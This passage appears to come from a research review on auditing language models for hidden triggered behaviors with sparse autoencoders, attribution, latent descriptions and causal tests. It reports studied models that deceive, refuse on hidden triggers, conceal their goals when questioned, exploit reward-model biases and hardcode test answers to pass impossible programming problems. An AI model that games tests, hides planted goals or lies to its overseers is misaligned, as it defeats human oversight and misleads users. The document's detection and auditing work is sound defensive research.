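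Dupre la Tour and Mossing also differ in using the projection a·d and ignoring the SAE's encoder. An inactive latent can then get a score if its direction overlaps with that of an active one. If the directions for "fruit" and "food and diet" had a cosine similarity of 0.3, an activation of 0.4 on the second would add 0.12 to the projection onto the first. That would give "fruit" a score of about 0.1 on prompts that never mention it, enough for second place. This might occasionally help a blind auditor, but it would also raise the scores of many latents that merely resemble an active one.

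### When the straight line is wrong

The peach example assumed that "fruit" has the same gradient score whether or not the prompt triggers the refusal, which is unlikely. Suppose the model can only refuse or answer, and the log-odds of refusing are 2h − 5, where h is the activation of "fruit". The model refuses 0.7% of the time at h = 0 and 99.3% of the time at h = 5.

Setting h back to zero would raise the loss on the refusal from 0.007 to 5.007, so the true effect is 5.0. But at h = 5 the model is already almost certain to refuse, so a small change in h barely changes the loss. The gradient score there is only 0.013, and the attribution score is 0.07, about 75 times smaller than the true effect. "Fruit" would therefore rank below "declining a request" even though it caused the refusal. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the same problem as a gradient taken on the plateau of a sigmoid.

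Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual activation. With ten points, as Marks and colleagues use, the estimate here becomes 5.5, which is only 10% too high. The points near h = 0 and h = 2 are on the steep part of the curve, which the single gradient at h = 5 misses. This method needs more backward passes, but the auditor can move all the latents of one layer along the path together, so the number of passes does not grow with the size of the dictionary.

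It is less clear how often this matters for real latents. Marks and colleagues found the plain estimate accurate for SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a very small model, except in the earliest layers, where it was too low. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimate with exact measurements for about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found a correlation of at least 0.9996.

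The estimate was less accurate for whole attention heads, which change the activations much more than one latent does. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds, so measurements at the component itself will not predict that error. A backdoor trained to fire on 99% of triggered prompts is much more likely to be on a plateau than the behaviors they tested, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

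They also propose a correction that uses the curvature of the loss and needs one extra backward pass for each component. On a name-completion task with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and applying it in five small steps reduced the error to 4%. With 2 million latents, an auditor could apply the correction only to a shortlist. It would also do little for the refusal example, raising the estimate from 0.07 to 0.40. On one task with a small Pythia model, the single-step version increased the error from 22% to 47%, though smaller steps fixed that.

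A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), relies on the fact that a component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task. It measures a few components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the others. An auditor with several examples of one suspicious behavior could probably do something similar.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking instead of calculating it. The method uses two runs of the model, one with the behavior and one without. It keeps the k highest-scoring components from the first run, replaces the others with their values from the second, and adjusts the scores so that the behavior survives. Because k is different at every step, the result is a full ordering. The method scores 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behavior, compared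 with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it was also tested on SAE latents. But it needs a contrasting prompt for each example, such as the same request without the trigger, which is hard to write without some idea of the trigger.

### Two replies to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample two replies to the same prompt, C with the behavior and C′ without it. They subtract each latent's attribution score for one reply from its score for the other, then average the difference over many pairs. The subtraction is meant to remove the many latents that make any sensible reply more likely, such as those for English or the subject of the question.

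A prompt's activations don't depend on the reply that follows, so the two scores share the factor (a − ā)·d. Their difference is

−((g_C − g_C′)·d)((a − ā)·d),

where g_C and g_C′ are the gradients for the two replies. A latent that helps both equally gets zero. A latent that favors the refusal and works against the normal answer gets credit for both.

The score estimates how much each latent active on the prompt raised the probability of C. We can't tell from the pair why the model misbehaved in one sample and not the other, because the prompt was identical and the samples differed only through random token choice.

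Comparing two replies also removes the saturation that comes from the output probability. In the refusal example, the probability of refusing flattens out near 100%, but the log-odds do not. At h = 5 the difference in attribution is 10, and setting h to zero would reduce the log-odds by 10. The comparison doesn't remove saturation inside the network, which occurs, for example, if a later layer's output depends on whether fruit is present but not on how much.

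Averaging over pairs also reduces noise, which matters because with 2 million latents, some will score highly by chance. An auditor can guard against this by ranking latents on half of the pairs and checking the top-ranked ones on the other half.

### Two case studies at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first tried this on a model that became broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They chose prompts that only sometimes led to misaligned replies and collected 35 pairs. They then took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. Many looked relevant. The vocabulary tokens closest to their directions included "outrage" for the first latent, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

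For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They steered with each latent from the two lists, subtracting its direction in the misaligned model or adding it in the aligned one. GPT-5 graded the replies. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

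The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs, steering in either direction gave the same result.

Attribution used examples of the behavior sorted into good and bad, while the other ranking used a second model. The test also favored attribution, which is meant to estimate causal effects, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing were not surprised that it won. Even so, an auditor who has such examples should use them.

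*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) ranked latents by change in activation in four open-weight models and steered with about 30 candidates from each. A latent's rank did not correlate with how well it steered. Guo and colleagues tested attribution on 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's language. When they ablated single latents, attribution predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, while a linear fit between activations and outputs predicted it in only 17% to 35%. Attribution was less reliable for strong steering, and at five times a latent's maximum activation it was off by more than half for most latents.

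The same latent ranked first in both of OpenAI's case studies. It also had the strongest steering effect of any latent on the lists, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model in the first study started with no misaligned behavior. The latent is most active on heated political argument, its closest tokens include "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces violent or extreme rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

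Surprisingly, one latent can drive two such different faults, and that latent might be worth checking early in any audit. But finding a latent that contributes to many kinds of bad behavior does little to identify the trigger for a particular one. Neither model had a hidden trigger, so the case studies don't show whether attribution would find one.

### Getting examples from a model with a trigger

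A reliable trigger withholds the examples that the method needs, so the auditor's best hope is that the boundary around the trigger leaks.

Hidden conditional behavior often does occur sometimes, even when the trigger is unknown. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. At that rate, about 400 samples would yield 35 misaligned answers and plenty of aligned ones to pair with them. The latents for fishing would be active on the prompt, so attribution would have a fair chance of ranking them highly.

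Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, but rose to between 22% and 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string and insecure code made up 20% to 90% of the data. Someone still has to think of trying fishing or Python, but the prompt doesn't have to match the trigger exactly.

Prompts that resemble a trigger can elicit the behavior even when the trigger is artificial. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behavior to a newly invented token, but prompts that merely resembled the training cue still increased misalignment. English synonyms for the token often did too, though their effect varied a lot between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back a suppressed behavior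 more strongly when their activations are closer to those of the training context, and that activation similarity predicts the strength of this effect better than text similarity does. An auditor who doesn't know the training context but has found one prompt that occasionally works could look for others with similar activations, which might be closer to the trigger.

Another way to choose prompts requires a clean model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. One of the paper's backdoors responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7. A high score suggests which prompts to sample more, but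 it doesn't mean that the model will misbehave on a near miss, especially since training included near misses with normal answers.

The behavior may also occur, though rarely, without any apparent cue. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) found that backdoored agents misbehaved on about 1% of 5,000 ordinary requests when the trigger was one word, and on about 0.1% when it was four or five words. Collecting 35 examples would take about 3,500 requests in the first case and 35,000 in the second.

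Generating that many replies is feasible, but recognizing the bad ones is harder. If a grader model wrongly flagged 1% of the normal replies, 35,000 replies would yield 35 real examples and about 350 false alarms. An auditor who doesn't know what the behavior looks like also couldn't write the grader's instructions.

Attribution can also be computed on a suspicious reply written as a prefill, but the score then reflects why the model gives some probability to text it didn't generate. If the trigger isn't in the prompt, its latent has no activation to multiply by the gradient, so it scores zero and latents such as "declining a request" rank highest instead. Unfamiliar text can also distort the gradients. For these reasons, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on replies that the model has produced. The gradient score is the better choice for a reply that it hasn't produced.

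Prefilling the normal reply should be less of a problem. If the model always refuses on a prompt, the refusal is still its own, and the auditor lacks only a normal reply to compare it with. The auditor could take a helpful answer from another model. The difference in attribution between the two replies would still show which latents on the prompt favor refusing. Nobody in these studies tried this, but it would extend the method to triggers that always produce the behavior.

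An auditor can also use the two scores in sequence. On the prompts about travel and spreadsheets, the gradient score suggests "fruit". The auditor then asks about a peach, and the model refuses. Attribution on that refusal can test whether "fruit" or something else in the message contributed to it.

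## Can a language model pick out the suspicious latents by reading their descriptions?

The scores covered so far rank latents, but an auditor still has to find out what the top ones are about. Many public SAEs come with a short description of each latent, so a language model can read the descriptions of the top latents and pick out any that look suspicious. It could even skip the ranking and read the descriptions for the whole dictionary. At 20 words each, the descriptions of 65,536 latents total about 1.3 million words, which a model can read with little compute.

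### Where descriptions come from

Usually, a language model writes a latent's description by reading passages on which the latent was active and stating what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collected activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked. Describing a million latents this way costs about $200.

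A latent's description depends on which passages it is written from. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used five of the 20 passages with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top passages are specific but often fail on weaker activations. Descriptions written from passages sampled across the whole range cover more cases, but some are too broad to mean much.

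An auditor can also describe a latent by what it makes the model write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. A language model then summarizes the highest-scoring tokens, which are the ones the direction promotes. This helps when the texts that activate a latent follow no simple pattern. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose inputs have no simple description but which makes the model write words related to reputation. In the tests by Cywiński and colleagues, lists of such tokens revealed secrets better than written descriptions did.

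To score a description, researchers have a second model read it and predict where the latent will be active. In detection, the model judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones where the latent is active. In simulation, an older test, it predicts an activation strength for every token, which costs at least five times as much. Of the three, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Some researchers also test whether a description predicts how strongly the latent activates. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small Gemini model writes a description from 10 documents, then sorts 50 documents by how active it expects the latent to be.

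A high description score does not guarantee that a latent responds to everything its description covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly generated text that fitted their descriptions. Eight latents with description scores above 0.9 were not active on any of it. The way the new passages began may explain three of these cases, but the other five are a reason for caution. An auditor who tests a "fruit" latent with a few sentences about fruit and sees no activation might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent fruit.

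Some latents may have no clear meaning to describe. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tried to pick out the one passage in a set of five that did not activate a given latent. They succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For about one latent in seven, they succeeded less than 30% of the time. An automated pipeline will usually write a plausible description even for those latents.

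### How descriptions mislead

Broad descriptions are the most common problem. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a newer method for describing latents, has a filter that screens for descriptions like "things", "terms" and "important words". Descriptions with more content can also be too broad. If the pipeline labels the "fruit" latent "nouns for everyday objects", nobody will pick it out as suspicious.

The descriptions may also be based on text that differs from the text in the audit. In the web sample that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the latents in one 131,000-latent SAE were never active, so the pipeline had no passages to base their descriptions on. With text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% were never active. A latent for an odd string like |DEPLOYMENT| could easily have no description, or one based on a few unrelated passages.

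Fine-tuning causes a different problem, because the descriptions usually come from the original model. In the invented model that refuses fruit, the "fruit" latent still responds to fruit, so its old description is still correct, but later layers now turn its activation into a refusal. The top passages wouldn't reveal this change, and the promoted tokens wouldn't either, because they are calculated without the later layers. A language model looking for signs of unwarranted refusal would therefore have no reason to select "fruit".

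Latents with alarming descriptions are often unrelated to any hidden behavior. Any model trained on ordinary text has latents for crime, lying and violence, because people write about those subjects. The latents involved in the hidden behavior may have dull descriptions or none.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents labeled as deception are active when a model lies. They had 38 models play a game in which lying about their secret role helped them win, and every model lied at least once. In SAEs for Google's Gemma, latents labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies, though one for secrecy was reliably active. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception, and none of them stopped the lying, although the same tool could stop the model from mentioning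 bananas.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the samples were small. A likely explanation is that a latent labeled "deception" tracks text about deception rather than the model saying something false. The researchers then compared replies that carried out an insider trade with replies that refused. The latents that differed most included "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". Someone screening descriptions for dishonesty would pass over both, although both may differ only because a trade order contains quantities.

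### Why ranking should come before reading

Even a good screener returns mostly false alarms if it reads the whole dictionary. Suppose 5 of 65,536 latents are relevant, and the screener flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 4 relevant latents and about 655 irrelevant ones, so only about 0.6% of the flagged latents are relevant. A person spending two minutes on each would need about 22 hours to check all 659.

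A false alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. In the sleeper-agent study by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, Claude flagged 4% of random latents. At that rate, the screener would return more than 2,600 irrelevant latents.

Suppose the auditor first ranks the latents and has the screener read only the top 200, which include two of the five relevant ones. OpenAI's ranking by change in activation captured the same share in its top 100. The screener will return on average 1.6 relevant latents and 2 irrelevant ones, so nearly half of those it returns will be relevant. To match that proportion on the whole dictionary, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 13,000. The ranking misses three of the relevant latents, but an auditor may need only one good lead.

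*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that a ranking can leave only a handful of latents to read. The researchers trained models to pursue odd hidden goals, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the goal than on controls. In a Mistral model, the highest-ranked relevant latent was 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. But the ranking used transcripts that already contained the hidden behavior, so an auditor could have learned about the dessert by reading them.

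### The AuditBench test

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of whether descriptions help an auditor. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others are conditional. For example, one model withholds information when users might harm animals, and another embeds messages about AI welfare in its output only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data.

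Each behavior appears in four models that were trained differently. Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behavior came up. The researchers then trained every model not to confess when questioned, using either examples of good denials or a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

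The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It is told that someone planted a behavior, and it can always chat with the suspect model and set its system prompt. It may also have one additional tool in each test. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to 10 guesses, and another model judges whether any of them matches the behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each suspect model and tool.

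The SAE tool gives the agent descriptions of latents that were active on 50 generic prompts, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?" It reads activations at layer 50 and keeps the 50 most active latents on each token. Haiku first removes latents whose descriptions concern syntax, formatting or other generic features. It then scores each token from 0 to 1 on how well its remaining latents fit a common theme. The tool discards tokens that score below 0.4.

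This ranking uses raw activation. It doesn't weight latents by rarity or compare them with the original Llama, and either change might have helped. The theme filter could also remove the latent an auditor most wants to see, because one odd latent among dozens of unrelated ones would be discarded along with its token. The filter is also instructed to reject latents about the assistant's communication style, which could hide a latent for flattery.

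With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model writes the openings of many documents, the suspect model continues them as plain text, and the agent reads the results. Similar tools reached 51.6% by collecting prefilled replies and 53.2% by having the suspect model write the user's messages. SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of training.

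The tools that use the model's internals did best on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. On those models, the agent averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on conversations, the figures were 34.4% with the tools and 33.5% with chat alone. After the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

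These are corrected figures. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for chat alone. They also found a bug in the data for the stronger method, which had taught some models to continue a reply by writing the user's next message, so they retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. SAEs gave only limited help in both versions.

The SAE tool can work, as it did on a model that expresses skepticism about regulating AI when a user discusses specific legislation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The latent descriptions mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time for any one model. The researchers chose this example from 56 models,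 so some luck is possible, but the descriptions do explain the improvement.

Three other tools did better on the same model. The tool that continues documents and the one that collects prefilled replies each succeeded in 15 runs. Activation oracles, which describe activations directly, succeeded in 14.

This model had also learned from documents about its own behavior, which probably explains why questions about hidden goals activated latents for regulation. A backdoor learned from demonstrations might not create this association. None of the tools that use model internals helped with the model that praises only Anthropic researchers.

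The hidden behavior can be weak in some models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B, and only 7 clearly showed their stated behavior. The main results use the Llama versions, which all showed their behavior more often than the original Llama. Even so, an audit may sometimes fail because the model shows little of the behavior.

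### Evidence that the agent saw but did not use

One of the models cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers that the tests expect and presenting the result as a complete solution. The SAE tool gave the agent a highly relevant description, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never gave the model an impossible problem.

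Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap. They also tested, without the agent, whether a tool's output contained useful evidence. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the true behavior and had it judge whether each piece of output would help an auditor discover it. This is much easier than guessing the behavior. The phrase about competitive programming looks like a strong clue if you already know the behavior, but otherwise it could refer to hundreds of harmless things.

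A latent for programming contests does not stand out in a list of 50. It would be much more suspicious if a comparison with the original Llama showed that it was active on questions about hidden goals only in this model. The agent would still have to work out what the model does wrong in programming contests, because the description names only the subject.

The gap also affects tools that don't use SAEs. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations in which a model became increasingly enthusiastic, and the agent mistook this for flattery. Tools can also distract the agent. Steering the suspect model toward honesty made it claim faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

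Improving a tool can remove much of the gap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an improved version of the honesty steering on the models trained on documents. The agent succeeded 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% with the original version. None of these studies improved the SAE tool comparably, so its poor result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. A more capable agent might also use the same descriptions better.

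### Describing activations instead of latents

An auditor can instead train a language model to answer questions about activations directly, without using a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic calls such a model an activation oracle. Its training tasks include answering questions about hidden instructions, classification, and predicting the text before or after a token from that token's activation. To find the secret word in a Taboo model, the auditor gives the oracle the activations from the template token that opens the assistant's turn and asks, "What is the secret word?"

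Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even though they were trained only on activations from the original models. On AuditBench, they were one of the two strongest tools that use model internals.

However, an oracle only answers the question it is given, unlike an SAE, which lists the features it finds without being asked about them. An oracle may also make its own inferences. If an activation contains several facts that suggest a user is Irish, the oracle might report that the model had inferred that the user is Irish, even if it hadn't.

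A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the suspect model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

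Researchers tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits known biases of the reward model, the system that graded its replies during training. One supposed bias is a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Auditing agents with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the model's training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for particular biases, such as the chocolate one, but none for the idea that connects the biases.

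The autoencoder had an advantage here because it started as a copy of the suspect model and so contained what that model had learned. Some of its explanations named the invented study that had taught the model about the biases. These explanations may have come partly from what the copy had already learned and not from the activation. An auditor can still use them as leads, but they are weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an autoencoder trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models.

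The explanations also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more often true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the part of a released autoencoder that recovers activations could be used to detect false details. The correct explanation fitted an activation better than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it fitted better than a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from chance with 35 cases. An auditor looking for a trigger often needs to make this kind of distinction, such as between a model that refuses fruit and one that refuses vegetables.

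Another approach is to make the suspect model describe its own behavior. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on using about 600 models with known behaviors. When they attached it to AuditBench models, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs. The best other tool in their comparison reached 53%, but a tool in the corrected AuditBench results reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead is uncertain.

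Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on on models that answer harmful requests only when the request is in a secret code. The add-on's output mentioned the loss of refusals at least once for seven of nine models, but never the code. The researchers think this is because the code names had appeared only in users' messages, which the model had never learned to write. The result fits a concern that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise about their own method, that a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

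Compute requirements also limit these methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the main stage of training on a 27-billion-parameter model. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE can process far more text, so an auditor could use one to choose which tokens to have described.

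When the trigger is unknown, latent descriptions have another advantage over an oracle or autoencoder, which can describe only what is in an activation. A latent that the gradient score ranks highly has a description even if it was never active.

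## How can one tell whether a highly ranked latent drives the behavior?

A description like "fruit" is a guess about what a latent represents. To find out whether the latent affects the hidden behavior, the auditor has to change the latent's activation and see whether the behavior changes.

A latent can play one of three roles. A detector is active when the trigger is present. A carrier passes the trigger's effect on to later layers, for example as a "refuse this request" state. A readout reflects an output that is already determined, as when a latent for French words is active because the model is about to write French. All three can be active on exactly the same prompts, so a ranking by activation can't separate them.

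An auditor can run two causal tests on a latent, and it can pass one and fail the other. In a suppression test, the auditor ablates the latent on prompts that contain the trigger. If the behavior stops, the latent was necessary for it. In an induction test, the auditor steers with the latent on prompts without the trigger. If the behavior appears, adding the latent's direction is enough to cause it, although the trigger may normally work in some other way.

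### The latents behind a language switch

Antoun and colleagues ran both tests on Gaperon, their language-switching models. They trained separate SAEs on a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, the MLP processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which both add their outputs.

They kept up to ten latents from each SAE, ranked by F1 as before. To test suppression, they added the trigger to 100 English prompts, ablated the chosen latents together, and used a language classifier to label the model's continuations. To test induction, they left the trigger out and steered with one latent at a time, at up to four times its estimated maximum activation on clean text.

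These are the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with SAEs whose training data included extra triggered examples:

| Trigger | Activations | F1 | Switch rate when steering | Drop in switch rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
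| German | MLP | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

F1 is perfect in every row, but only the residual stream gives any control over the behavior. A row can combine results from different SAEs, but in the strongest French SAE alone, ablation reduced the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English.

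Earlier work on the French trigger suggests why the other two sites failed. Attention in the early layers combines information about the trigger's words at the trigger's last token, the residual stream carries this signal through the middle layers, and the final MLP uses it to produce French. By layer 15 the signal is already in the residual stream, so removing what that layer's attention or MLP adds probably makes little difference.

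Ablating the German trigger's latents reduced the switch rate from 92% to zero, but steering with them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was too rare in the training data, at less than 1%, for one direction to produce it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a latent from an SAE trained without the trigger text switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. That latent may simply represent German, while the trigger's latents represent something else. In the strongest French SAE, the best detector for the French trigger was also the best detector for the German one. If this shared latent represents the presence of a trigger, and other activations determine the language, removing it would stop either switch, but adding it would not produce German.

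At layer 31, close to the output, the best French latent was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that its precision was 19%. It promoted common French function words. Gradient-based attribution ranked each of the layer's three candidates among the 20 most influential latents on at least 68% of prompts. Yet steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three changed the French rate from 71% to 77%, so they look like readouts of the behavior. A high attribution score is therefore a reason to run steering and ablation tests, but it can't replace them.

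A low F1 doesn't rule out control either. At layer 12 of the 1-billion-parameter model, the best F1 for German was only 0.25, but ablation reduced the switch rate by up to 86 percentage points.

### When an ablation counts

Antoun and colleagues ablated latents by replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the chosen latents. Even the full reconstruction can weaken the backdoor, so they counted a drop in language switching only if the model still switched on at least half of the triggered prompts with the full reconstruction.

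The rule excluded half of the residual-stream results in the layer 15 comparison. Two of the SAEs had an F1 of 1.0 for both triggers, but with their reconstructions, the model never switched to French and switched to German on only 11% and 33% of prompts, even before any latent was removed. Measured against the original model, the ablation would have appeared to suppress the switching almost completely. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the reconstruction as its baseline for the same reason.

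One can also subtract only the latent's contribution, h_j d_j, from the original activation. This keeps everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The behavior may then survive because that remainder carries part of the signal, so a negative result is less informative.

The successful ablations are also imprecise tests of individual latents. Antoun and colleagues trained the strongest French SAE to have about one active latent per token. If it met that target, removing the latent active on the trigger's last token removed nearly everything the SAE had represented there. The model returned to English, so it could still continue the text, but an SAE with more active latents per token would give better evidence about a specific latent.

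### Controls

Large changes to a model's activations often have visible effects, even when their direction is random. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for latents that affect how Gemma 3 4B speaks as an assistant, as an assigned character, or in a story. They counted a latent's effect as stable if a language model judge found it in at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups. When they steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, using strengths taken from real latents, 72%, 60% and 40% of the directions met the same standard.

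However, none of the random directions made a character break off and speak as an AI assistant, which several of the real latents did. The auditor should therefore measure how often random latents produce the suspected behavior itself, since they will almost always have some visible effect. One random direction is too few for this comparison, since in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) a single one shifted the measured outcome by about 7 and 8 percentage points at two steering strengths.

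An auditor who tries 200 latents at four strengths and reports the best one should do the same with 200 random latents and compare the best latent from each set. Picking the best of many attempts could easily account for a gap of 0.08 against 0.02, though it hardly matters for a gap like 0.89 against 0.02. For ablation, the random latents must be active on the same tokens as the candidate.

The auditor also has to check that the text still makes sense. A steering test that counts keywords will score repetition of the keyword as a success. A suppression test can likewise score gibberish as a success, because gibberish doesn't contain the hidden behavior. In another of the French SAEs, ablation reduced French from 89% to 28% of continuations, but only 47% were in English. The classifier put the remaining quarter in neither language, so part of the apparent suppression may have been damage.

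The auditor can check whether an ablation is specific by testing the model on unrelated tasks. Removing a model's ability to write French would stop the backdoor, but it would also stop the model from translating into French on request. Choosing latents that are inactive on translation requests makes this side effect less likely, and asking for translations during the ablation would test for it directly. For the model that refuses requests about fruit, the auditor would check that it still refuses to help with a crime.

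### Why removing a real cause may change nothing

A large SAE may have no single "fruit" latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one, such as separate latents for berries, citrus and melons. Ablating one leaves the others in place. In a related problem called absorption, a "fruit" latent does not activate on peaches because a more specific "peach" latent activates instead. The examples that most activate "fruit" look consistent, so an auditor reading them would not notice the gap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that measured absorption rates reach about 0.35 on average and are higher in larger and sparser SAEs, but these rates depend on hand-set thresholds.

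A model can also recompute information at another token. If the auditor removes the "fruit" information at the word "peach", the model may still recover the subject from "orchard" or "ripe". Danilov and colleagues give both reasons for preferring steering. In a preliminary check, they found that ablating a single latent rarely changed a behavior they already knew it was tied to.

The Gaperon results were more favorable, with one latent accounting for most of the drop in most of the positive cases. The largest exception was German at layer 12 of the small model, where the best single latent reduced the switch rate by 60 points and the whole group reduced it by 86. A group can also have less effect than one of its members. At layer 26 of the larger model, one French latent reduced the rate by 20 points, but its group reduced it by only 6. An auditor should therefore test latents both alone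 and together.

Other parts of the model can also hide some of a latent's effect. Suppose a latent adds 6 to the score for refusing, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the latent also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 4. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such a component a counterweight. They reduced the main signal in steps while four models classified statements as true or false. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 were counterweights, whose opposition shrank roughly in proportion to the signal. They had chosen directions related to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. To hide a latent's effect completely, a counterweight would have to cancel it almost exactly.

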